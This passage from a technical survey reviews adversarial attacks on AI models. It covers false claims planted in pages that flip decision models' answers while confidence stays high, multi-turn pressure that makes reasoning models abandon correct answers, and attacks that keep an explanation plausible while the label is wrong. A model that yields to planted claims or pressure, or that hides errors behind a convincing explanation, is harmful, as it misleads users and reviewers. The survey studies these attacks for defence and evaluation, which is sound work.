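| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% | 62.5% | 60.7% | 86.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% | 18.9% | 70.6% | 78.8% |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% | 63.0% | 42.7% | 75.5% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 84.2% |

These success rates don't follow the usual definition. Li and colleagues count a success only if the model picks the wrong answer that the claim favours, and they divide by all 1,440 tasks, including those the model gets wrong on the clean page.

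Their other figures include flips in the strict sense for Jev 1.13. Jev 1.13 answered 1,365 clean pages correctly. The claim about the answer flipped 838 of these, the claim about the data flipped 867, and about 523 flipped under both. That overlap is no larger than the 532 expected by chance if the two sets of failures were unrelated. Each claim alone flips less than 64% of the correct answers, but an attacker who can use either one flips 87%.

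Task difficulty helps explain the low overlap. False claims about the answer worked better on hard tasks, where the model seems less able to check them. False claims about the data worked better on easy tasks, where the model can do the calculation correctly but starts from the wrong meaning of the data. From the easiest level to the hardest, the share of Jev 1.13's correct answers that became errors with confidence of at least 0.8 rose from 26% to 65% for claims about the answer and fell from 66% to 11% for claims about the data.

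All four models were well calibrated on clean pages, but most were badly calibrated on altered ones:

| Model | ECE, clean | ECE, claim about the answer | ECE, claim about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 2.2% | 47.2% | 41.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 52.8% |
| Luna Decisions | 3.4% | 45.7% | 11.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 3.3% | 46.9% | 38.6% |

ECE mixes changes in accuracy with changes in confidence. When Jev 1.13 faced false claims about the answer, its accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, but its mean confidence fell by only 10 points, to 83%.

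To separate the two, Li and colleagues sort the tasks that a model answers correctly on the clean page into four groups, based on its answer on the altered page: correct with no loss of probability, correct with a loss, wrong with confidence below 0.8, and wrong with confidence of 0.8 or more.

| Model and false claim | Correct, no loss | Correct, with loss | Wrong, below 0.8 | Wrong, 0.8 or more |
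|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, answer | 1.3% | 37.3% | 15.2% | 46.2% |
| Jev 1.13, data | 2.6% | 33.9% | 20.9% | 42.6% |
| Jev 1.14, answer | 12.9% | 69.6% | 9.1% | 8.4% |
| Jev 1.14, data | 3.0% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 49.9% |
| Luna Decisions, answer | 7.5% | 32.5% | 23.1% | 36.9% |
| Luna Decisions, data | 2.6% | 50.0% | 39.8% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft Decision-1, answer | 2.4% | 43.1% | 8.2% | 46.3% |
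| Microsoft Decision-1, data | 5.1% | 36.1% | 18.6% | 40.3% |

False claims about the answer flipped about 61% of correct answers for Jev 1.13 and 60% for Luna Decisions, but 46% of Jev 1.13's correct answers became confident errors, compared with 37% for Luna Decisions. The models differ much more on false claims about the data, where a confidence threshold of 0.8 would block 84% of Luna Decisions' flips but only 33% of Jev 1.13's.

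This doesn't make Luna Decisions the better choice. Its mean confidence on clean pages is only 77%, so the same threshold withholds many of its correct answers. The percentages also refer to different sets of tasks, since Luna Decisions answered only 1,137 clean pages correctly. And the cost calculation needs the number of "correct, with loss" answers that fall below the threshold, but the four outcomes don't separate these from the ones that stay above it.

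Li and colleagues do report how many of Jev 1.13's answers pass two thresholds, over all 1,440 tasks:

| Page | Answers at 0.8 or more | Wrong among them | Answers at 0.95 or more | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,251 | 9 (0.7%) | 1,091 | 2 (0.2%) |
| Claim about the answer | 924 | 696 (75.3%) | 484 | 464 (95.9%) |
| Claim about the data | 700 | 586 (83.7%) | 350 | 317 (90.6%) |

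On clean pages, the lower threshold works well, withholding 66 of the model's 75 errors along with 123 correct answers. On altered pages, the answers that pass are wrong more often than those it withholds. For claims about the answer, 75% of the answers that pass are wrong, compared with 41% of those withheld. If every page were altered, neither threshold would be worth using at any w, because returning everything would be better up to a w of about 1.6 and withholding everything would be better above that.

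Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes the remaining answers even less reliable, though it cuts confident errors from 696 to 464. Li and colleagues chose the false claims before running the models and did not search for the most confident errors. An attacker who searched for them might get more errors past either threshold.

They also tried changing the instructions. Telling Jev 1.13 to ignore outside information reduced the average attack success rate from 62% to 10%, but a model can't follow this rule if its task depends on outside information. Telling it to weigh outside information cautiously against the original data helped against false claims about the answer. For claims about the data, this instruction prevented 19 successful attacks but caused 105 new ones.

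The last experiment compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model that is built on the same base model and can reason briefly before it answers. The experiment used 48 tasks, one for each combination of calculation type and difficulty level, so it had 96 altered pages. With low reasoning effort, the chat model wrote about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on average.

| Model | Correct on altered pages | Correct when told to be cautious | Mean response time |
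|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 29.2% | 38.5% | 0.16 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 54.2% | 68.8% | 1.20 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 83.3% | 95.8% | 1.84 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | 92.7% | 99.0% | 1.92 s |

The response times are for the ordinary instructions. Li and colleagues emphasize the rise from 38.5% to 95.8%, but about half of that rise, and most of the extra time, comes from switching to the chat model, before any reasoning is added. It is fairer to compare the chat model with and without reasoning. Under the ordinary instructions, it gets 52 of the 96 pages right without reasoning and 80 with it.

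That gain is too large to be noise, even with so few tasks. Low effort left 16 errors, so at most 16 pages can have gone from right to wrong and at most 44 from wrong to right. McNemar's z is therefore at least 28/√60, or about 3.6. If the two altered pages of each task always had the same result, z would still be at least 2.6. However, the chat model returned answers without probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether it was confident in its remaining errors.

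### Ranking errors and stopping them

Researchers often use AUROC to judge how well low confidence signals an attack. In this setting, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered input has lower confidence than a randomly chosen clean one. It equals the area under the curve that plots the share of altered inputs below a confidence threshold against the share of clean inputs below it (the false alarms) as the threshold moves. AUROC therefore averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one and usually has to keep false alarms rare.

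The difference can be extreme. Suppose that 90% of clean answers have confidence 0.99 and the other 10% have 0.60, while every altered answer has 0.80. Each altered answer has lower confidence than 90% of clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold high enough to stop the altered answers also withholds 10% of the clean ones. If the operator can accept only 5% false alarms, the threshold can't be above 0.60, so it stops no altered answers.

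In general, let s be the share of altered answers that a threshold stops at a false alarm rate f. The curve is no higher than s up to f and no higher than 1 after it, so the AUROC is at most sf + (1 − f). Rearranging gives

s ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / f

When a confidence threshold is set for 5% false alarms, an AUROC of 0.99 guarantees that it stops at least 80% of altered answers, but an AUROC of 0.95 or less does not guarantee that it stops any. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that low confidence distinguished altered answers well in text classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but a threshold set for the same false-alarm rate missed many of them.

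Stutz and colleagues leave out AUROC for a similar reason. They consider it unacceptable to reject a significant share of correct answers on clean inputs, so most of the curve covers thresholds that nobody would use.

The false alarm rate is less certain when fewer clean inputs are used to set the threshold. With 100 inputs, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms depends on the five or so least confident answers, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. With 1,000, the likely range is about 4% to 6%. A comparison of two models at a fixed false alarm rate should include this uncertainty, for example by bootstrapping both the clean inputs that set the threshold and the inputs that test it.

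Sometimes an attack disrupts the confidence ranking itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about pictures, and the attack reversed the confidence ranking of right and wrong answers. They also measured the error rate among the most confident answers as the share returned grew from none to all. The average of this error rate, called the area under the risk-coverage curve, rose from 0.30 on clean pictures to 0.80 under attack. With half of the answers wrong, a perfect ranking would give about 0.15 and a perfectly reversed one about 0.85. Accuracy among the returned answers fell at every confidence threshold they tested, so choosing a different threshold would not have solved the problem.

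Ordinary gradient attacks on images can also make confidence misleading. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) used low confidence to detect attacked images and got an AUROC of only 0.37 at a budget of 2/255. Confidence was usually higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so a confidence threshold would mostly have withheld clean images.

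A different score worked better. Kalita and Singh made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or some blur, and measured how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. This consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting attacked images. But it was worse than confidence at identifying ordinary mistakes on clean images, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation. An attacker who knows about the score can evade it by favouring alterations that still produce the wrong label after the mild changes, although far fewer attacks then succeed.

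## Models that predict through explanations

Many explanation-based models work in two steps. The first turns an input x into an explanation e(x), such as a few selected words or a list of concept scores. The second computes the label from the explanation alone:

label = g(e(x))

An attack on such a model can change the label only by changing the explanation. This may make the model more robust if the explanation leaves out whatever the attacker altered, or less robust if the explanation is easier to change than the features that a label-only model uses.

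### What a direct comparison needs

Finding out whether an explanation changes which inputs flip requires attacking an explanation-based model and a label-only model on the same inputs and keeping the results for each input. Few studies do this and report the overlap or the confidence of the errors. More often, studies test both kinds of model but report only an average for each. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), for example, attacked models that rate the emotions in a piece of music. The models had similar errors before the attack, but under attack the interpretable model's errors rose significantly less than those of two black-box models. Because the models predict numbers instead of labels, there are no flips to compare, and the averages don't show whether the same pieces of music led to large errors in each model.

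A study that could answer the question would record the following for every input:

| Column | Model | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| All label probabilities, clean and altered | Both | Flips, margins and confidence in wrong answers |
| Smallest budget that changes the label | Both | How easily the input breaks |
| Explanation, clean and altered | Explanation-based | Whether the explanation changed |
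| Label that the altered explanation supports | Explanation-based | Whether explanation and answer agree |
| Whether the explanation includes altered material | Explanation-based | Whether the first step blocked the attack |

The first two rows are enough for McNemar's test and kappa. The two models should share the same base network and training data, because a difference in either could otherwise explain a difference in the results. A retrained copy of the label-only model would give the noise baseline.

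The attack also has to suit each model. Selecting words is an all-or-nothing step, so the gradient may be useless for guiding the attack, as it was against one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

### Selecting text before predicting

In a rationale model, a network called the rationalizer scores each word or sentence and keeps only those with the highest scores. A second network, the predictor, makes its prediction from those alone. The two networks usually train together, with the correct label as the only feedback.

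*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested two such designs, VIB and SPECTRA, against an ordinary model that reads the full text. The attack added one sentence at the beginning or end of each text without changing the correct label. In one case, it added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable review of a beer's appearance. The full-text model changed its answer, but the rationale model left "horrible" out of its rationale and its answer stayed the same.

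Random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's score by only a point or two. Sentences written to resemble the question or the review lowered scores much more. The table gives each model's score before and after this stronger attack. The scores are accuracies in percent, except on SQuAD, where they measure the overlap with the correct answer's words.

| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
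|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues say in summary that rationale models often lost less than 10% where full-text models lost 11% to 27%, but the full-text losses in the table range from 7.7 to 34.3 points. A smaller loss doesn't always mean a better score under attack, because the rationale models often scored lower before the attack. Under attack, all three models score within a point of each other on MultiRC, and the full-text model is still ahead on SQuAD. The rationale models' clearest advantage is on beer reviews.

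On hotel reviews, selecting text before predicting reduced robustness. VIB's rationalizer selected "dirty" or "clean" in an added sentence about a car 98.5% of the time. On beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in an added sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The hotel task is to judge cleanliness, so "dirty" looks like strong evidence. If the predictor receives the adjective without "car", nothing in its input shows that the word is irrelevant, and the word also makes up a larger share of the selected text than of the full review.

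For fact checking, Chen and colleagues broke down VIB's accuracy under attack by what the rationalizer selected. The attack sentence came first in the text, and the relevant sentence is the one human annotators marked as evidence.

| | Attack sentence excluded | Attack sentence selected |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentence selected | 91.1% (32% of texts) | 83.3% (34%) |
| Relevant sentence missed | 77.7% (12%) | 73.6% (22%) |

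The gap between the best and worst cells, 91.1% and 73.6%, combines two effects. Averaged over the rows, accuracy is 87% when the rationalizer excludes the attack sentence and 80% when it selects it. Averaged over the columns, accuracy is 87% when the rationalizer finds the relevant sentence and 75% when it misses it. Missing the relevant sentence is associated with a larger loss than selecting the attack sentence. Part of both gaps may exist without any attack, since the rationalizer probably selects better on easy texts. Comparing each text with its clean version would show how many of the errors are flips.

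Training the rationalizer on human-marked evidence made it less robust. It then selected the attack sentence in 88% of texts instead of 56%, and the losses under attack grew by 3 to 9 points on the three tasks with such training. This may be because the attack sentences resemble the claim or question, as real evidence does. Training worked better when Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text as decoys and taught the rationalizer not to select them. VIB then selected the attack sentence in 9% of texts, and its loss on fact checking fell from 5.2 points to 0.6.

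Each loss in the first table is an average over two positions of the attack sentence, which can hide a serious weakness to one of them. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the attack sentence was at the end, but to 40.9 when it was at the beginning. As with bundled attacks, a per-input record should keep the worse of the two results.

The attack also used no information about the model. Chen and colleagues expected strong gradient-based attacks would probably break all the models, so their results show only that selection can help against text that isn't aimed at the rationalizer. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes two later efforts that used adversarial training to keep a rationale model's predictions stable. The paper's own attack targets the rationalizer directly and changes what it selects.

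### Concepts and prototypes

The second step of a concept-bottleneck model is usually linear, so the raw score of each label is a weighted sum of the concept scores. This makes it easy to calculate the smallest change in the concept scores that brings the correct label y level with another label t:

distance = (score of y − score of t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖

Here w_y and w_t are the two labels' weights. Suppose a model tells hawks from cranes by two concepts, a curved beak and long legs, and the hawk's weights minus the crane's are 3 and −4. A picture of a hawk has concept scores of 0.8 and 0.1. The hawk's lead is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.1 = 2, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The smallest change that makes the two labels tie lowers the beak score to 0.56 and raises the leg score to 0.42. If the model displays a concept as present when its score is above 0.5, the displayed explanation is still a curved beak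 without long legs.

The attacker can change the concept scores only by changing the pixels. If a pixel change of size s can move the concept scores by at most L · s, flipping the prediction for this picture takes a pixel change of at least 0.4/L. A defence that increases the distance therefore helps only if it doesn't also increase L.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, May 2026) applied this formula to a model that recognizes 15 bird species from 312 concepts. The average distance was 0.46. Adding a penalty for small distances during training raised it to about 4,250 at one setting, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6%. At the setting Sridhar recommends, the distance was 14.3 and accuracy was 70.2%. The paper's summary reports a distance of over 4,200 and accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but these two figures come from different settings.

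The largest distances are also impossible for pictures that the model classifies correctly. Each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most √312, or 17.7, apart. If the model labels another picture differently, its answer must change somewhere between the two pictures' scores, so the nearest change is at most 17.7 away. An average of 4,250 must therefore reflect something other than robustness on correctly classified pictures. The study shows that the concept layer is a possible target, but it does not compare the model with a label-only one, and its evidence for the defence is weak.

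In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues come closest to the comparison described above. They gave the same pictures to a standard classifier and a concept-bottleneck model built on the same network. The pictures came from an image generator, so they could shift the random numbers from which it makes a picture, or reverse named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and generate the picture again. They used only pictures that both models gave the same label, and counted a flip whenever a model's label changed.

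On pictures of birds with 15 concepts, the results depended on the test:

| Test | More robust model |
|---|---|
| Random shifts of the generator's input | Standard, but not significantly |
| Five reversed concepts, chosen at random | Standard, significantly |
| Certified radius for the generator's input | Standard |
| Attack on the generator's input | Concept bottleneck |
| Attack on the concepts | Standard |

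On an easier set of ten classes, almost no predictions flipped for either model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck moves a model's sensitivity from one kind of change to another without necessarily reducing it. They argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed. A 2024 study found that concept bottlenecks resisted weak and moderate attacks better than ordinary models, while a 2023 study found that the concept scores themselves were fragile.

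The conclusion fits the two attack results, but some of the other evidence is weak. The significance test treats five subsets of 200 pictures as independent, although they may overlap. Reversing five of a bird's 15 concepts may also produce a picture of another species. Changing the label would then be correct, but it would make a model that relies on the concepts look fragile. The number of concepts had no clear effect. With 27 concepts on the easier classes, the largest change flipped 9.29% of labels for the bottleneck and 9.42% for the standard model. With 36 concepts, it flipped 3.11% and 2.65%. The differences between the models are about one and five pictures in 1,000.

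The main results are flip rates for each model, so they don't show whether the two models flip on the same pictures or how confident they are afterwards. The same experiment could provide both measurements, since the models were given the same pictures.

Ordinary image damage, such as noise or blur, also changes concept scores a lot. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, ran clean and damaged versions of each picture through three concept-bottleneck models. At the worst level of damage, the highest-scoring concept changed for 82–91% of ImageNet pictures and 89–100% of bird pictures, averaged over ten kinds of damage. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70–75% to 27–35%.

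Part of the problem in one model is that it divides each concept's activation by its usual variation. In a picture of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's activation by only 0.00008, but that was almost three times its usual variation, and the label changed to "American egret". A simple linear classifier that predicted only labels from the same image features, without concepts, was more accurate than all three bottleneck models on both clean and damaged pictures. The damage was random, however, so this comparison doesn't measure robustness to adversarial attacks.

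Some concepts were much more stable than others. When Zhang, Prasse and colleagues kept only the most stable ones and retrained the final step, accuracy on moderately damaged pictures rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped.

Prototype models have similar weaknesses. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) attacked a model that compares handwritten digits with 15 learned prototypes. The nearest prototype was correct for clean digits but usually wrong under attack. For example, an altered 2 was closest to a prototype of 0. The explanation matches the wrong label in such cases, so it gives a reviewer no sign of the error.

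An attacker can also change where a prototype seems to match. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) altered photographs of birds so that a prototype of a head matched a patch on the bird's stomach. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a different threat model, in which someone with access to training replaces the prototypes with uninformative ones.

### Written explanations and reasoning

A model can write its explanation before or after it chooses a label, and the order determines whether the explanation can affect robustness. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built both kinds of model in *e-SNLI*, for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One model predicted a label and then explained it. The other wrote an explanation first, and a separate network predicted the label from the explanation alone.

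| Model | Accuracy | Correct explanations, where the label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Label first | 84.0% | 35% |
| Explanation first | 81.7% | 64% |

In the label-first model, the explanation can't affect the label at test time, so any gain in robustness must come from training. If an attack flips the label, the model generates an explanation for the wrong label. The explanation-first model is a true bottleneck, like a rationale model. Camburu and colleagues did not attack either model, but one of their experiments suggests why explanations might help. They trained models on only the second sentence, which isn't enough to solve the task properly. These models got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting patterns in the wording, but only about 7 of 100 explanations. Requiring a model to generate an explanation first may therefore make it harder for the model to rely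 on such patterns, though it doesn't make the model resistant to an attacker who targets the explanation.

Modern reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, are less strict because they can still see the question when they answer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, February 2026) tested nine of them on 700 four-option questions. After each correct answer, the model received eight challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure?", "Most people disagree with this" or the suggestion of a particular wrong answer. The original question never changed, so these are attacks through conversation, not adversarial examples in the sense used so far.

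All of the nine models except Claude-4.5 were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without such reasoning. The consistency score penalizes early failures most. Suggesting a wrong answer was among the most effective challenges against every model, while claiming to be an expert was the least effective against most.

The average accuracy after a challenge hides how many questions flip at some point. The last column here comes from the counts that Li, Krishnan and Padman give for each model:

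| Model | Average accuracy after a challenge | Correct answers that flipped at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 97.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 97.1% | 14.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 96.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 95.0% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 40.4% |
| Claude-4.5 | 86.3% | 52.3% |

Claude-4.5 was right after 86% of challenges, but more than half of its correct answers flipped at least once. On half of the questions where this happened, the model stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right answer.

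Each model was challenged only on the questions it had answered correctly, 664 for Claude-4.5 and 578 for GPT-5.1. The questions that only Claude-4.5 got right may be harder to defend, but they can't explain the gap. Even if as many of its flips as possible were on those questions, Claude-4.5 still flipped on at least 41% of the questions both models got right, compared with at most 6% for GPT-5.1.

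The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the nine models are also newer and differ in many other ways. The 48-task experiment in the previous section, which ran one chat model with and without reasoning, is better evidence that reasoning can help. There is also no control for the effect of asking again. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) found that when three language models were asked to reconsider, their second answers were often less accurate than their first. A neutral follow-up message would show how many flips are due to pressure and how many to being asked twice.

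Li, Krishnan and Padman also tried a defence that had worked for ordinary language models. It writes the model's confidence in each earlier answer into the conversation, so that the model can take it into account when challenged. The detailed results are for GPT-5.1:

| Confidence written into the conversation | Average accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.50% | 1.765 |
| From the whole response | 98.39% | 1.773 |
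| From the answer only | 98.29% | 1.769 |
| Random number from 0.5 to 1 | 98.88% | 1.778 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman emphasize that random numbers worked better than real confidence scores, but the differences are tiny and the table has no confidence intervals. The model was already right 98.5% of the time, so it had little room to improve. On the consistency score, all three versions did slightly better than no defence. The safer conclusion is that the real confidence scores gave no detectable benefit.

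### Reading confidence after generated text

Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute the failure to overconfidence caused by long reasoning. Confidence averaged 93.5% and ranged from 75% to 100%, whether or not the answers were right. But the way they calculated it may account for much of this. The model ended each response with "The correct answer:" followed by its choice, X, and the confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of these five parts:

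confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p_X)^(1/5)

The first four parts are a fixed phrase that the model was told to write, so their probabilities should be close to 1. The confidence is then about the fifth root of p_X. If the model gives its choice a probability of 0.25, which is chance among four options, the formula gives 0.76. A probability of 0.71 becomes 0.93. The formula would therefore give roughly the reported range and average for a model whose real confidence ranged from chance to certainty and averaged around 70%.

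Taking a fifth root doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't explain why they separated right from wrong answers so poorly (AUROC 0.57). That is the stronger evidence against the defence. The claim that the least confident answers flip most often is weaker. About 18 of the 193 answers in the least confident third flipped (9.3%), compared with about 12 of 193 in the most confident third (6.2%). Chance could easily produce this difference.

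Confidence after reasoning has a more basic problem. The probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning that the model has just written, and reasoning that ends with "so it must be B" makes B almost certain. The probability of an answer to the question itself is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning)

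Suppose a model's reasoning leads to A 70% of the time and to B 30% of the time, and the model then gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.99. A single response will show 99% confidence whichever answer it reaches, but the overall probability of A is only 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. If an attack changes the split to 40% and 60%, the most common answer changes from A to B, but each response still shows 99% confidence. The margin measured after the reasoning would not show that the most common answer was close to changing.

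A better measure of confidence is the share of several independent responses that reach the same answer, though it is noisy. With ten responses and a true share of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14, so comparing two models requires many questions or many responses per question. A record for a reasoning model should contain this share before and after the attack, as well as the probability of the final answer in each response.

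Studies without an attacker disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models became more confident in their chosen option when they reasoned first, especially when they were wrong, and that calibration got worse for most models. But *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which studied confidence that models state in words, found that six reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. Their calibration also improved as the reasoning went on.

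The two results are compatible because they concern different models and different kinds of confidence. Exploring alternatives and backtracking can reveal uncertainty that a model can report, even if the probability of its final answer is close to 1 by then. Pawitan and Holmes likewise found that token probabilities only partly explained the confidence models reported. A comparison of two models under attack should therefore use the same kind of confidence for both.

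### When the label and the explanation come apart

With the explanation in the record, each attacked input has one of four outcomes. Here are invented results for a model that answered 1,000 clean inputs correctly and flipped on 400:

| | Explanation similar | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Label holds | 450 | 150 |
| Label flips | 80 | 320 |

The attack success rate is 40%, which does not count the 150 inputs for which only the explanation changed. The 80 flips with a similar explanation are the hardest for a reviewer to catch. Filling in the table requires a threshold for how different two explanations must be to count as changed. One can measure the overlap between the two sets of selected words or, for concepts, between the two sets of five highest-scoring concepts. The threshold can come from random alterations of the same size as the attack's, for example the difference in explanation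 that only 5% of them exceed.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues designed an attack that changes which words a rationale model selects but not the label it predicts. They used gradients to find 25 words that changed the selection as much as possible with little effect on the label, and inserted the same words into every text, five at each of five positions. One version of the attack steers the model away from the words it selected before, and another makes it select the inserted words. In one example, the model still labeled a beer review correctly after the attack inserted "yet coincidentally first as given", but the words it selected no longer explained the label.

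In 200 tests on five models and five datasets, the models tended to select meaningless words more often under attack. Stronger language encoders and training on human-marked evidence made the selection easier to disrupt. Chen and colleagues similarly found that such training made the labels less robust.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues measure the change in explanation only on inputs whose label stays the same, because when the label flips, the explanation usually changes too. A comparison of two models on this measure should use only the inputs whose label flips in neither model, just as a comparison of their confidence in wrong answers should use only the inputs whose label flips in both.

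An attacker doesn't always need the model's gradients to do this. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) used only a classifier's predictions and explanations. The attack took the most important pixels from a picture of the runner-up class and blended them into the original with a weight of 3% to 15%. This changed the maps of important pixels much more than random noise did, without changing the predicted class. A separate method produces these maps after the prediction, so the attack reveals a weakness in the explanation, not in the classifier.

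Explanations can change while the label stays the same, even without an attacker. In Zhang, Prasse and colleagues' study of damaged images, one concept-bottleneck model was still right on 35% of ImageNet pictures at the worst level of damage, but its top concept had changed on 83%. So at least 18% of pictures, more than half of those labelled correctly, had a different top concept. This does no harm when only the label is needed, but it might when a doctor chooses a treatment based on the stated reason for a diagnosis.

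The opposite case, where the label flips but the explanation stays exactly the same, is impossible if the label depends only on the explanation. But people usually see a simplified version of the explanation. In the hawk example, the label can flip while the list of present and absent concepts stays the same. The record should therefore contain the full concept scores as well as what the user sees.

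When a separate method produces the explanation, nothing ensures that it matches the label. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) exploits this in classifiers of signals such as heart recordings. Its attack forces the classifier to give a chosen wrong label while the explanation still highlights the part of the signal that supports the right one. The attack first finds a short stretch of the signal that affects both outputs, then changes the frequencies within that stretch. Ordinary attacks make small changes throughout the signal, which tends to spread the explanation over all of it.

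The table compares this attack with PGD, the standard gradient attack, and with random changes. Success is the share of signals that got the chosen wrong label. Match measures how well the explanation from the TimeX++ method picks out the correct part of the signal, where 1 is perfect. The first three datasets are artificial and the last contains real heart recordings.

| Dataset | Success, PGD | Success, Wang and colleagues | Match, random changes | Match, PGD | Match, Wang and colleagues |
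|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.786 | 0.258 | 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.502 | 0.568 | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.452 | 0.484 | 0.661 |
| ECG | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.713 |

On LowVar, PGD ruins the explanation, which could alert a reviewer, while the new attack succeeds equally often and leaves a good explanation. Wang and colleagues present this as the general pattern, but on the other three datasets, PGD leaves explanations about as good as random changes do, and those changes gave the chosen wrong label at most 9% of the time. On these datasets, average explanation quality would give little warning even of an ordinary attack. The new attack leaves explanations better than random changes do.

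In real use, a reviewer never sees the clean input, so they can't tell whether an explanation has changed, only whether it seems to support the answer. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that an explanation can help an attacker convince an expert that a wrong classification is right. To test this, another column could record whether reviewers accept or reject the model's answer on each altered input, with only some of them shown the explanation. If reviewers accept more wrong answers when they see the explanation, it is helping the attacker.
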